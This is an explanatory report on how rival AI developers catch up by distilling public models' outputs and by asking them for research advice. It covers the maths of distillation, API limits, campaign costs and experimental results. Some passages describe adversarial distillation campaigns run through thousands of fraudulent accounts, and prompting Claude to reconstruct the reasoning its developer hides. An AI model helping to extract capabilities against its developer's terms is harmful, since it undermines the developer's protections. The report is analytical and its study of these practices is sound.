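# Distillation and research advice from public AI models as ways for followers to catch up

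## Public models, private leads and the two routes to catching up

Companies that develop large AI models usually earn money by letting other people use them, and those users can include competitors. A competitor can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them, which researchers call distillation. It can also ask the model for help with its own research. Both practices raise the question of whether a developer that lets everyone use a strong model also gives rivals the model's abilities, and if so, how many of those abilities and how soon.

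The leader is the developer with the strongest model, and a follower is a rival trying to catch up. The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a given level of ability and the follower reaching it.

### How developers build a model and how outsiders reach it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the developer trains the model on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language, facts and code, but it is a poor assistant because it may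 continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that uses tools and works through long tasks. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which someone supplies example questions with good replies, and training adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more likely. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the good ones. For mathematics and code, a program can often judge the attempts by checking the final number or running tests.

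According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, post-training needs only moderate computing power but a lot of labour, although artificially generated data is reducing the labour needed. Much of that labour goes into producing good examples, and followers can use a strong public model to produce them cheaply.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. This reasoning trace is attractive training material because it shows the steps as well as the result. Developers know this, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* notes that companies with reasoning models typically obscure the full trace from users. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

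Most people use a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT. Programs use it through an API, a paid interface that takes requests and returns replies. Either way, the user sees only what the model writes, and the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. A request and its reply are together called an exchange, and developers measure the size of distillation campaigns in exchanges.

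Some developers go further and let anyone download the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu as examples, and distinguishes these open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. For the purpose of catching up, a public model is any model that outsiders can query, whether or not they can download it.

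An open-weight release gives a follower more than any number of exchanges with the model could, because the follower can run the model or train it further instead of imitating it from the outside. This happens in both directions between the US and China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. The harder case is a model like Claude or GPT, which outsiders can query as much as they can pay for but can't download.

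### A lead over the public and a lead over rivals

A developer has a lead over the public when its best model is stronger than anything outsiders can use. It has a private lead when its best model, released or not, is stronger than what its rivals have. A developer can have either lead without the other, but people often confuse the two when they call a company "ahead".

Take the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025. An experimental OpenAI model solved the problems at the level of a human gold medallist, and Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, observed shortly afterwards that OpenAI would not release it for months. OpenAI therefore had a lead over the public in this kind of mathematics. It had little or no private lead over Google, whose Gemini Deep Think reached the same standard in the same competition. (One contest is narrow evidence, and it does not settle which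 company had the better model overall.)

Something similar may now be true on a larger scale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far stronger than the ones they sell. So each has a large lead over the public, though neither is necessarily ahead of the other.

The reverse case is a developer that releases its best model the day it is ready. It has no lead over the public, but it keeps a private lead for as long as its rivals cannot build an equally good model. Anyone willing to pay can use Anthropic's strongest public model today, while *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public proprietary one.

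Models released only to selected organisations, a middle category between public and internal models, became more common in 2026. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April but gave it only to selected partners, because it judged the model's skill at finding security holes too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it released Fable 5, the first model of that class open to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as other models released only to selected organisations.

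Developers can also withdraw access after granting it. Anthropic pulled both Fable and the restricted Mythos because of US export controls. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to company notices collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Followers can only learn from models they can use. They can't collect any answers from an internal model, and can collect few from a model restricted to a short list of vetted users. When a leader releases its best model, its lead over the public disappears at once, by definition. Whether and how much its private lead shrinks is an empirical question that depends on how much followers can learn from using the model.

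### What distillation and research advice each provide

Suppose a follower wants its model to write better code. Its engineers assemble tens of thousands of programming problems and send each one to the leader's model through the API. They test the programs it returns and discard the ones that fail. They then fine-tune their own model on the remaining problems, each paired with its solution. The leader's model is the teacher and the follower's model is the student.

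The follower has gained training data of a quality that it would otherwise have had to buy from skilled programmers or generate with its own weaker model. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most of what people now call distillation uses synthetic data like this, usually from an API. He considers synthetic data arguably the most useful single tool researchers have for improving models day to day.

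Suppose the same follower has a training run in trouble. Its model's error falls steadily for two days and then shoots up. An engineer pastes the logs and the training code into the leader's public model and asks why. The reply gives two possible causes, a step size that is too large or a corrupt batch of data, and includes a short script to find out which. This is research advice, which ranges from answering one question to writing the code and carrying out whole experiments. The follower gains some skilled labour and know-how that it can use again in the next run, but it does not train anything on the reply.

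Distillation takes many exchanges, concentrated on the ability the follower wants. The largest campaigns described in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges in total. Research advice can be very valuable even in a single exchange, and asking for it looks much like the ordinary work of any programmer with a paid account.

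The two routes may also differ in how far they can take a follower. Distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, though it can spread their abilities faster. Lambert disputes the stronger claim that a student can never surpass its teacher. He points out in Interconnects that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was at one time better than its larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to good internal distillation from Opus. But his example involves a company working on its own models, with access that no outside follower has. Research advice is not limited in this way in principle, because it helps the follower do its own research, which could produce abilities that the leader's models lack.

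Neither route supplies the leader's weights or its unpublished methods. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, identifies both as likely targets for theft. A teacher model's answers show how it behaves, but not which data its developer chose, in what order training used the data, or how the developer designed the rewards. A model that gives research advice draws on published work and general skill, and it can't reveal the company's secrets unless its developer trained it on internal documents. Good advice could still help a follower rediscover one of those secrets.

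Chips are a slightly less clear case. A follower that buys answers through an API is in effect briefly renting the leader's hardware, which is why Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". But the follower must still train the student and serve it to users on its own machines. Reinforcement learning takes especially large amounts of compute, because the student itself has to generate the attempts. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and uses this to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Its claim is somewhat more credible because Lambert, who gives distillation less weight than Anthropic does, also expects a chip shortage to hold followers back.

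### Theft, publications and authorised distillation

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at full strength immediately, without a training run, and can use the copy without accounts, limits or monitoring. Distillation does not involve stealing the weights, and the model remains a black box to the distiller, as Sokhansanj (2026) puts it in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. The follower trains a separate student model on the original model's answers. The student's quality depends partly on how many answers the follower can obtain and how much compute it can use to train on them.

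Political language tends to blur the distinction between stealing a model's weights and distilling the model. A bill before the US Congress is titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, although it concerns the extraction of abilities through queries. Sokhansanj objects to the word "theft" mainly on legal grounds, but the distinction matters just as much for estimating leads. Stolen weights would eliminate the lag behind that model for any follower with the hardware to run it, whereas distillation shortens the lag by an amount that has to be measured.

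A paper or technical report explains a method, but followers must reproduce the result with their own data and chips, whereas distillation gives them samples of the result without explaining the method. Sokhansanj notes that the leading companies now complaining of distillation themselves benefited from published research and open-source software.

These channels feed into one another. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis of the Chinese AI industry which argues that abilities extracted by a few developers then spread to others through published techniques and open-weight releases. A company could therefore benefit from Claude's answers without sending Claude a request. This spread also makes it hard to tell whether a sudden improvement in a follower's model came from distillation, someone else's paper or the follower's own engineers. The same article argues for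 sanctions on the Chinese developers but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one of them. Confident claims that a particular company does or does not depend on distillation therefore deserve some suspicion.

These disputes are over authorisation, and nobody in them objects to distillation itself. Anthropic says leading developers "routinely distill their own models" to make smaller and cheaper versions for customers. Even the US security agencies that condemned Chinese companies in September 2026 for distilling on an industrial scale called the technique legitimate and useful, according to *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it takes place inside one company or under a permissive licence from the developer of the original model. It calls distillation adversarial when outsiders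 work from a model's outputs, often covertly and in breach of the terms of use.

That line is less clear in practice. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Most of the accusations that make news concern Chinese followers. The most recent is against Moonshot, which OpenAI accused of wide-scale distillation in September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

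Authorised distillation also has technical advantages. A company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal activations, or on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word. It can also use a teacher it has never released, and Lambert writes that leading developers keep internal models for generating training data. An outside follower has only the text that a public model returns.

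## How a rival trains a model on another model's answers

Distillation started as a way for a company to shrink its own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace large, slow models at Google with small ones that were fast enough to serve many users. Their method trains the small model on the probability that the large model, called the teacher, assigns to every possible answer, but an outside follower can usually get only the teacher's text.

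### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training data shows only which token came next. Hinton and colleagues saw that a trained model's probabilities for the wrong answers are also informative. In their example, an image model gives a picture of a BMW a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student model that learns these ratios learns something about how the teacher model generalises.

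The trouble is that such probabilities are often so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten the distribution by dividing every score by a number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

Here vᵢ is the teacher's score for token i, pᵢ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. The student's own scores go through the same formula at the same temperature and give its probabilities, qᵢ. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is then

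L = T² × KL(p ‖ q) = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the student's distribution q is from the teacher's distribution p, and it is zero only when they match. (The 2015 paper uses a slightly different quantity, the cross-entropy. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out, the two differ by an amount that the student cannot affect, so training comes out the same.)

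The factor T² keeps the training signal at roughly the same strength when the temperature changes. Dividing the scores by T weakens the signal, and flattening both distributions weakens it further by bringing them closer together, so the signal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T². Multiplying by T² offsets this. Without the correction, a developer who also trains on the correct answers would upset the balance between the two signals with every change of temperature. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

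Suppose the prompt is "She poured the coffee into a" and the vocabulary has only three words. The scores below are invented.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.787 | 0.665 | 0.576 |
| mug | 2 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.245 | 0.212 |
| bucket | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.212 |

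At T = 2 the three words contribute 0.0957, 0.0352 and −0.0771, which sum to 0.0538. Multiplying by T² = 4 gives a loss of about 0.215.

The student already gives "cup" the highest probability, but it gives "mug" and "bucket" equal probabilities. To reduce the loss, training raises the scores of "cup" and "mug" and lowers the score of "bucket". If the follower sees only the teacher's text, and the teacher wrote "cup", training instead raises "cup" and lowers "mug" and "bucket" by the same amount, because the text doesn't show which of those two is more likely. The follower could send the prompt repeatedly and count the words, but this teacher writes "bucket" only about once in 63 replies. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more at every position in the answer.

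### What an API returns

Full matching requires the teacher's probability for every token at every position, and a student that divides text into the same tokens. Commercial APIs offer far less. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes an option that returns the probabilities of at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Support for such options can differ for newer reasoning models, according to the same page. Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, listed the option as unsupported for reasoning models at the time of o3 and o4-mini. Users in a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, report that GPT-5 series models return an error message about the same restriction, although one user got some probabilities from GPT-5.1.

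Claude has an interface that accepts software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for probabilities and always leaves that field of the reply empty. So a follower might get some of the probabilities from some models, but should expect only text from the strongest ones. This is why Lambert writes in Interconnects that distillation in the original technical sense is not possible through an API.

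### Training on the teacher's text

The usual substitute is to train on the teacher's answers as if they were examples written by an expert. *SODA* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to distilling closed models. A follower starts by choosing prompts that suit what it wants to copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes copying one ability, such as solving mathematics problems, from copying a model's general behaviour as an assistant. Copying general behaviour needs prompts from a broad range of subjects and typically a much larger budget, so a follower with limited access does better to concentrate on one valuable skill.

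The prompts can come from public collections, from the follower's own users or from the teacher itself. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection*, started from a public set of 540,000 mathematics problems taken from a web forum and used 25,000 of them. (Their teacher was an open-weight model, QwQ-32B, but the basic procedure is the same with a closed one.)

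The follower then collects answers, often several per prompt, because a teacher model that fails a hard problem once may solve it on the next try. OpenAI's API can return up to 128 answers to a single request. Claude's compatibility interface returns only one, so the follower has to resend the prompt for each additional answer.

The follower then filters the answers. For mathematics it compares the final answer with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. He et al. kept 11,500 correct solutions in all. Essays, legal advice and conversation have no answer key, so the follower has to use human graders or, at lower cost, a model that grades against a written list of criteria.

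The last step is to fine-tune the student on what remains. The loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer to it, and N is the number of such pairs that survived the filter. The term yₜ is the answer's token number t, and q is the probability that the student gives to that token after reading the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Training therefore raises the student's probability of writing what the teacher wrote, token by token. The sum covers only the tokens of the answer, as *SODA* specifies, so the student doesn't learn to write prompts.

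A follower can also use another model without training directly on its answers. Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation is fairly benign and uses a strong model to process and refine data that the developer already has. This uses many of the strong model's tokens to produce a few good ones. Anthropic found some followers using Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks, rather than answers, for their own models to train on.

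### Reasoning traces and recordings of agents

Reasoning traces give the student far more to learn from than final answers do. An answer of "42" is a few tokens at most, while a full solution can have thousands, and the student is trained to predict each one from those before it. The loss is the same as before, but the training text now includes the reasoning trace before the answer.

Developers of closed models mostly hide their models' reasoning, so a follower that wants to train on it can ask the model for a reconstruction instead. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. A reconstruction may leave out the false starts and checks that helped the model find the answer, so it is probably somewhat worse training data. But getting one takes only ordinary access to the model's text.

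Training an agent requires a different kind of example, a step-by-step recording of a task. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small open models to carry out tasks in a web browser, such as ordering a list of products and reporting the confirmation codes. The teacher did the tasks first. At every step, it received a description of the current page and wrote its thoughts, a running plan, a note for its own memory and one command, such as a click. Ishmam and Marino kept only the recordings of successful attempts and fine-tuned the student to reproduce each step. A follower can do the same through any API that returns text, if it runs the browser itself.

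A student trained on recordings sees only the situations that the teacher got into, and a competent teacher rarely ends up on the wrong page. When the student makes a mistake, it reaches a situation its training never covered and is likely to make another. Single answers have this weakness to a lesser degree. Song and Zheng give the classical worst case, in which a student errs with a small probability ε at each step and the total number of bad steps can grow in proportion to εT², where T is the number of steps in the task. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 50 steps, a student that recovers immediately from each mistake averages half a bad step per task, while one that never recovers averages about 11.

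Ishmam and Marino's remedy is to have the teacher correct the student's failed attempts at the tasks. The teacher reads the recording of each failure, finds the first wrong step and rewrites the steps from there on, so its corrections apply to situations the student actually gets into. This works through text alone, but the follower has to send its own model's output to the leader and pay for the teacher to read long recordings.

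### The teacher as grader

A follower can also have the teacher grade each of the student's attempts against a rubric, and use the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. The student can then find a solution that the teacher would never have written, as long as the teacher recognises it as good. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way.

The rival again needs only text from the other model, but it needs new grades for as long as the student model keeps changing. With 10,000 tasks and eight attempts at each, a single pass takes 80,000 grading requests. DeepSeek's whole campaign involved about 150,000 exchanges, and grading was only one of its purposes. Lambert considers it extremely unlikely that these exchanges fed a live training run, because the requests were spread over so many accounts. He thinks DeepSeek was experimenting with rubrics.

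Some methods need fewer requests to the teacher. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected answers from GPT-5-Chat and trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell them apart from the student's answers. The discriminator's score served as the student's reward. The discriminator kept learning as the student improved, so a crude imitation could not keep earning a high reward. The follower collects the teacher's answers once and does the rest, including the compute-heavy reinforcement learning, on its own machines.

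Fine-tuning on filtered answers also works well as a first step before reinforcement learning. A student that never solves a task gets no reward to learn from, and some fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions can get it to succeed occasionally.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines the 2015 method with training on the student's own attempts. The student generates an answer, and the teacher computes, at each position, the probability it would have given each possible next token. The student learns from all of these probabilities, including those at the positions where it made mistakes.

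*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common version as also the lightest, since it scores only the token that the student actually chose. Song and Zheng write the score as

rₜ = ln(p(yₜ) / q(yₜ))

where p(yₜ) and q(yₜ) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that token after the same preceding text. A positive score makes the token more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If the student in the coffee example writes "bucket", the score is ln(0.016 / 0.107), or about −1.9. If it writes "mug", the score is about +0.1. This is much denser feedback than one grade for a whole answer, although a low score for "bucket" does not reveal which word would have been better.

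Averaged over the student's choices, these scores measure KL(q ‖ p), the reverse of the divergence Hinton used. It penalises the student mainly for writing things to which the teacher gives a low probability, whereas Hinton's version penalises it for neglecting things to which the teacher gives a high one. A small student that cannot copy everything will tend to copy one or two of the teacher's behaviours closely under the reverse version, and to copy more of them less closely under Hinton's.

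On-policy distillation requires a teacher that can score text it did not write. OpenAI's API gives probabilities only for tokens that its own model produced, so it does not meet this requirement even where the probability option works. A follower can use the method with an open-weight teacher, and a leader can use it with its own unreleased models, but a follower distilling Claude cannot. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a text-only substitute must draw useful guidance from the teacher's text and apply it to answers from the current version of the student. The discriminator of Ye and colleagues does both, but it gives one score per answer instead of one per token.

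The teacher's scores can also be wrong, because a model that solves problems well on its own can be a mediocre guide to a student's confused reasoning. Song and Zheng cite work on mathematical reasoning in which the teacher became less accurate at finishing a solution as the part already written by the student got longer.

### How many tokens, and at what price

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, about 16 million together. Lambert, writing in Interconnects the same month, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 7.5 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. He thinks a tenfold increase on Olmo's set would be very reasonable. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 4 billion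 tokens.

This comparison somewhat overstates how much training data the campaigns collected, because an agent's exchange is largely input. The model reads the code, the web page and the history of the task before it writes a few lines. If a fifth of the tokens were Claude's own output, the follower would have 30 to 80 billion tokens to train on. If filtering removed half of those, 15 to 40 billion would remain, which is still about one to two times the size of Olmo's entire set.

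Each $1 increase in the price per million tokens adds $150,000 to $400,000 to the bill. The estimates below assume Anthropic's list prices in early 2026. The mid-sized Sonnet models cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the larger Opus 4.6 costs $5 and $25.

| Model and mix of tokens | Average price per million | 150 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
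| Sonnet, four-fifths input | $5.40 | $0.8 million | $2.2 million |
| Sonnet, all output | $15 | $2.3 million | $6 million |
| Opus, four-fifths input | $9 | $1.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Opus, all output | $25 | $3.8 million | $10 million |

These figures are rough because Anthropic did not say which models the two companies used or how the tokens divided between input and output. Lambert notes that it also did not say whether the traffic came through the API, the chat app or its coding tool. Subscriptions, discounts for repeated input and resellers' margins would change the bill too. The two campaigns together probably cost between one and ten million dollars, not counting the cost of training the student models.

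Buying answers through an API also requires no long commitment. A follower can spend $20,000 on a trial and stop if the student model doesn't improve. A developer that makes its own synthetic data needs a cluster, and Lambert says that generating the data for Olmo 3 took millions of GPU hours, on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits.

### Where the process breaks down

Lambert writes that researchers have seen many cases where data from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse, which he attributes to subtle interactions between the new data and the rest of the training set. He considers working out how to use the answers a research problem in itself, so two followers with the same 16 million exchanges could get quite different results.

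One known cause is a mismatch between teacher and student. He and colleagues measured how predictable each of the teacher's solutions was for a small student, and found that the student learned more from the most predictable ones than from solutions picked at random. Long, intricate reasoning that suits a large model can be too hard for a small one. Song and Zheng describe a related result from pretraining. When the student's size and training data are fixed, a better teacher helps up to a point, after which further improvement makes the student worse. That experiment used the teacher's full probabilities and general text, so the result may not carry over exactly to fine-tuning on an API's answers. But it suggests that the leader's newest model is not necessarily the best teacher for a follower with a much smaller one.

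Style is another cause. When Ishmam and Marino had a strong model correct a small web agent, the corrections were several times as hard for the agent to predict as its own writing, and up to ten times as hard in the reasoning parts. The command that fixed the mistake accounted for only a few percent of the loss, so ordinary fine-tuning would have mostly taught the agent to imitate the strong model's phrasing. They therefore asked the strong model to write its corrections in the agent's style, and gave more weight to the parts of the reasoning that made the right command more likely.

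The student also copies the teacher's errors. The fine-tuning loss doesn't measure truth, so training makes the student more likely to repeat any statement that passes the filter, whether true or false. Filters catch wrong final answers, but they miss right answers reached by bad reasoning and programs that pass the tests but fail on other inputs. If the follower has no answer key and uses the same teacher as the grader, errors that the teacher consistently makes will usually get through.

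The last problem is that the follower writes prompts only for abilities it knows about, so the student may not learn the leader's other abilities. This is harder to notice because the follower never collected the missing data. For example, if the leader's model is unusually good at spotting flaws in experimental designs but nobody asks it to, that ability won't appear in its answers. The student may still learn some related skill from the other answers, but the follower can't count on it.

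The original method tolerated gaps in the training examples better. Hinton and colleagues trained a student model to read handwritten digits using examples that included no 3s. After they corrected a single number that biased the student against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities, which showed which images of other digits looked a little like a 3. The student would not have had this information if the teacher had only named each digit.

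## How much ability passes from teacher to student in experiments

A student's score after distillation is hard to interpret on its own. To work out how much the student gained from its teacher, one also needs the score it had before and the teacher's score on the same test. These three numbers give the share of the gap closed:

G = (S₁ − S₀) / (T − S₀)

S₀ is the student's score before distillation, S₁ is its score afterwards, and T is the teacher's score. G is 0 if the student learned nothing, 1 if it caught up with the teacher, and negative if distillation made it worse.

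In their 2015 paper, Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognition models and distilled them into one model of ordinary size. A normally trained model of that size classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly. The ten together reached 61.1%, and the distilled model reached 60.8%. So G = (60.8 − 58.9) / (61.1 − 58.9) = 1.9 / 2.2, or about 86%. The conditions were close to ideal, though, because the student learned from the teachers' full probabilities and was as large as any one of them.

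Ideally, an estimate of a lead would set S₀ to the score the follower would have reached by other means, since a rival that couldn't distil would still find some way to improve its model. Few experiments measure that score.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and said the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage.

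Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* with three base models, the largest with 13 billion weights. They collected their main training set without querying ChatGPT, because users had already posted so many of its answers online. The set combined about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

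On standard tests of exam questions, factual knowledge and programming, the students did no better than the base models they had started from, and sometimes did worse, so G in the formula was around zero or below. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, however, about 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

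The crowd workers had mostly responded to style. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the student both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's list was mostly right, while the student's was entirely wrong but stated just as confidently. A rater without expert knowledge, or without time to look things up, would probably miss the errors.

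Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. A student fine-tuned on these alone improved sharply on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" explains its results by arguing that a base model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that the imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set. Moving to a larger base model improved the students far more than adding imitation data did. The paper therefore advises open developers to build better base models instead of copying ChatGPT.

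The measurements still look sound, but the title's claim that imitation is a "false promise" is less convincing now. Followers start from much stronger base models, and Gudibande and colleagues allowed that imitation could replace hand-written training examples if the base model was good enough. Their data also contained hardly any of the long reasoning that later models write before they answer.

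### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a reasoning model whose full traces anyone could read. The paper also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained the distilled student by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the examples contained reasoning, and the rest covered general tasks such as writing. DeepSeek trained the other model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps.

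| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| MATH-500 (easier competition maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

The last column uses the model trained by reinforcement learning alone as S₀, so it measures what the teacher added beyond a fairly serious attempt to do without one. A longer or better-tuned reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the difference. The student closed about two-thirds of the gap in programming, more than that on AIME, and less than half on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge. The smaller gain in science fits the results from 2023. A student can learn from reasoning traces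 how to break up a problem, check a step and go back after a mistake, and then apply these methods to the knowledge already in its base model.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models from several families on the same maths questions, either by reinforcement learning or by distillation from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning led to a higher average score across three maths tests in almost every case.

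The choice of teacher probably explains much of this disagreement. R1 has 671 billion weights, so a student with 32 billion could learn a lot from it. The Qwen teacher, with 14 billion weights, was much closer to its students, and it had been trained by the same method that Javaheri and colleagues compared with distillation.

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, although Javaheri and colleagues had enough compute to test the combination only on models of up to 3 billion weights. Distillation also did more than reinforcement learning to raise how often a student solved a problem at least once in many attempts, which gives later reinforcement learning more successes to reward. For example, a student that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost never succeed in a batch of 64. If distillation raises the rate to one in 50, about 73% of batches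 will contain at least one success, and further training can make successes more common.

A well-equipped follower will do reinforcement learning whether or not it distils, so its gain from the teacher is the difference between doing both and doing reinforcement learning alone. That gain is likely to be smaller than the one many experiments report, which is measured from a base model with no further training.

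### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

Closed models now mostly return a summary of their reasoning, so how much a student can learn from them depends largely on how useful those summaries are. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on the reasoning that three commercial models show their users. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, the student's score rose from 0.76% to between 51.75% and 54.78%, depending on the teacher. On MATH, a test of competition problems, it reached only 12.09% to 16.33%. Training on questions and answers without reasoning gave 11.25% on MATH, so the visible reasoning added about one to five points.

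No teacher can score above 100%, so the student closed at least 51% of the gap on GSM8K with even the least helpful of the three. That figure probably overstates how much ability passed to the student, because a starting score of 0.76% suggests that the base model was mostly failing to give its answers in the expected form, which almost any set of worked examples would fix. The distilled students also scored far below Meta's assistant version of the same model, which was made with ordinary post-training and, by Meta's own figures, scores 77.7% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH.

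Training in this test gave every example equal weight. In other tests, where the traces had been altered to spoil training, Allouah and colleagues concentrated training on the most useful examples, and the students' accuracy rose by roughly half in relative terms. A determined follower could probably get somewhat more out of summaries in the same way.

Anthropic has compared full and summarised reasoning on its own models, using tasks closer to what followers want. For its August 2026 risk report, it fine-tuned base models on transcripts of Claude's real traffic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, summarising the reasoning clearly reduced the students' gains in agentic coding and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed.

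In October, 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, covered the experiment behind Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The teacher was Claude Opus 4.8, and the students were tested on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix 500 real faults in open-source software. Students trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4%, and those trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 faults.

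Opus 4.8 itself scores 88.6% on this test, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, which takes the figure from Anthropic's documentation. So a student with the full traces ended up about eight points behind its teacher. But 许 does not name the student or give its score before distillation, and the gain depends heavily on that score. The table below shows the gain for four assumed starting scores.

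| Assumed score before distillation | Gap closed with full reasoning | Gap closed with summaries | Part of the gain lost by summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 76% | 14% |
| 40% | 83% | 65% | 21% |
| 60% | 71% | 41% | 42% |
| 70% | 56% | 10% | 83% |

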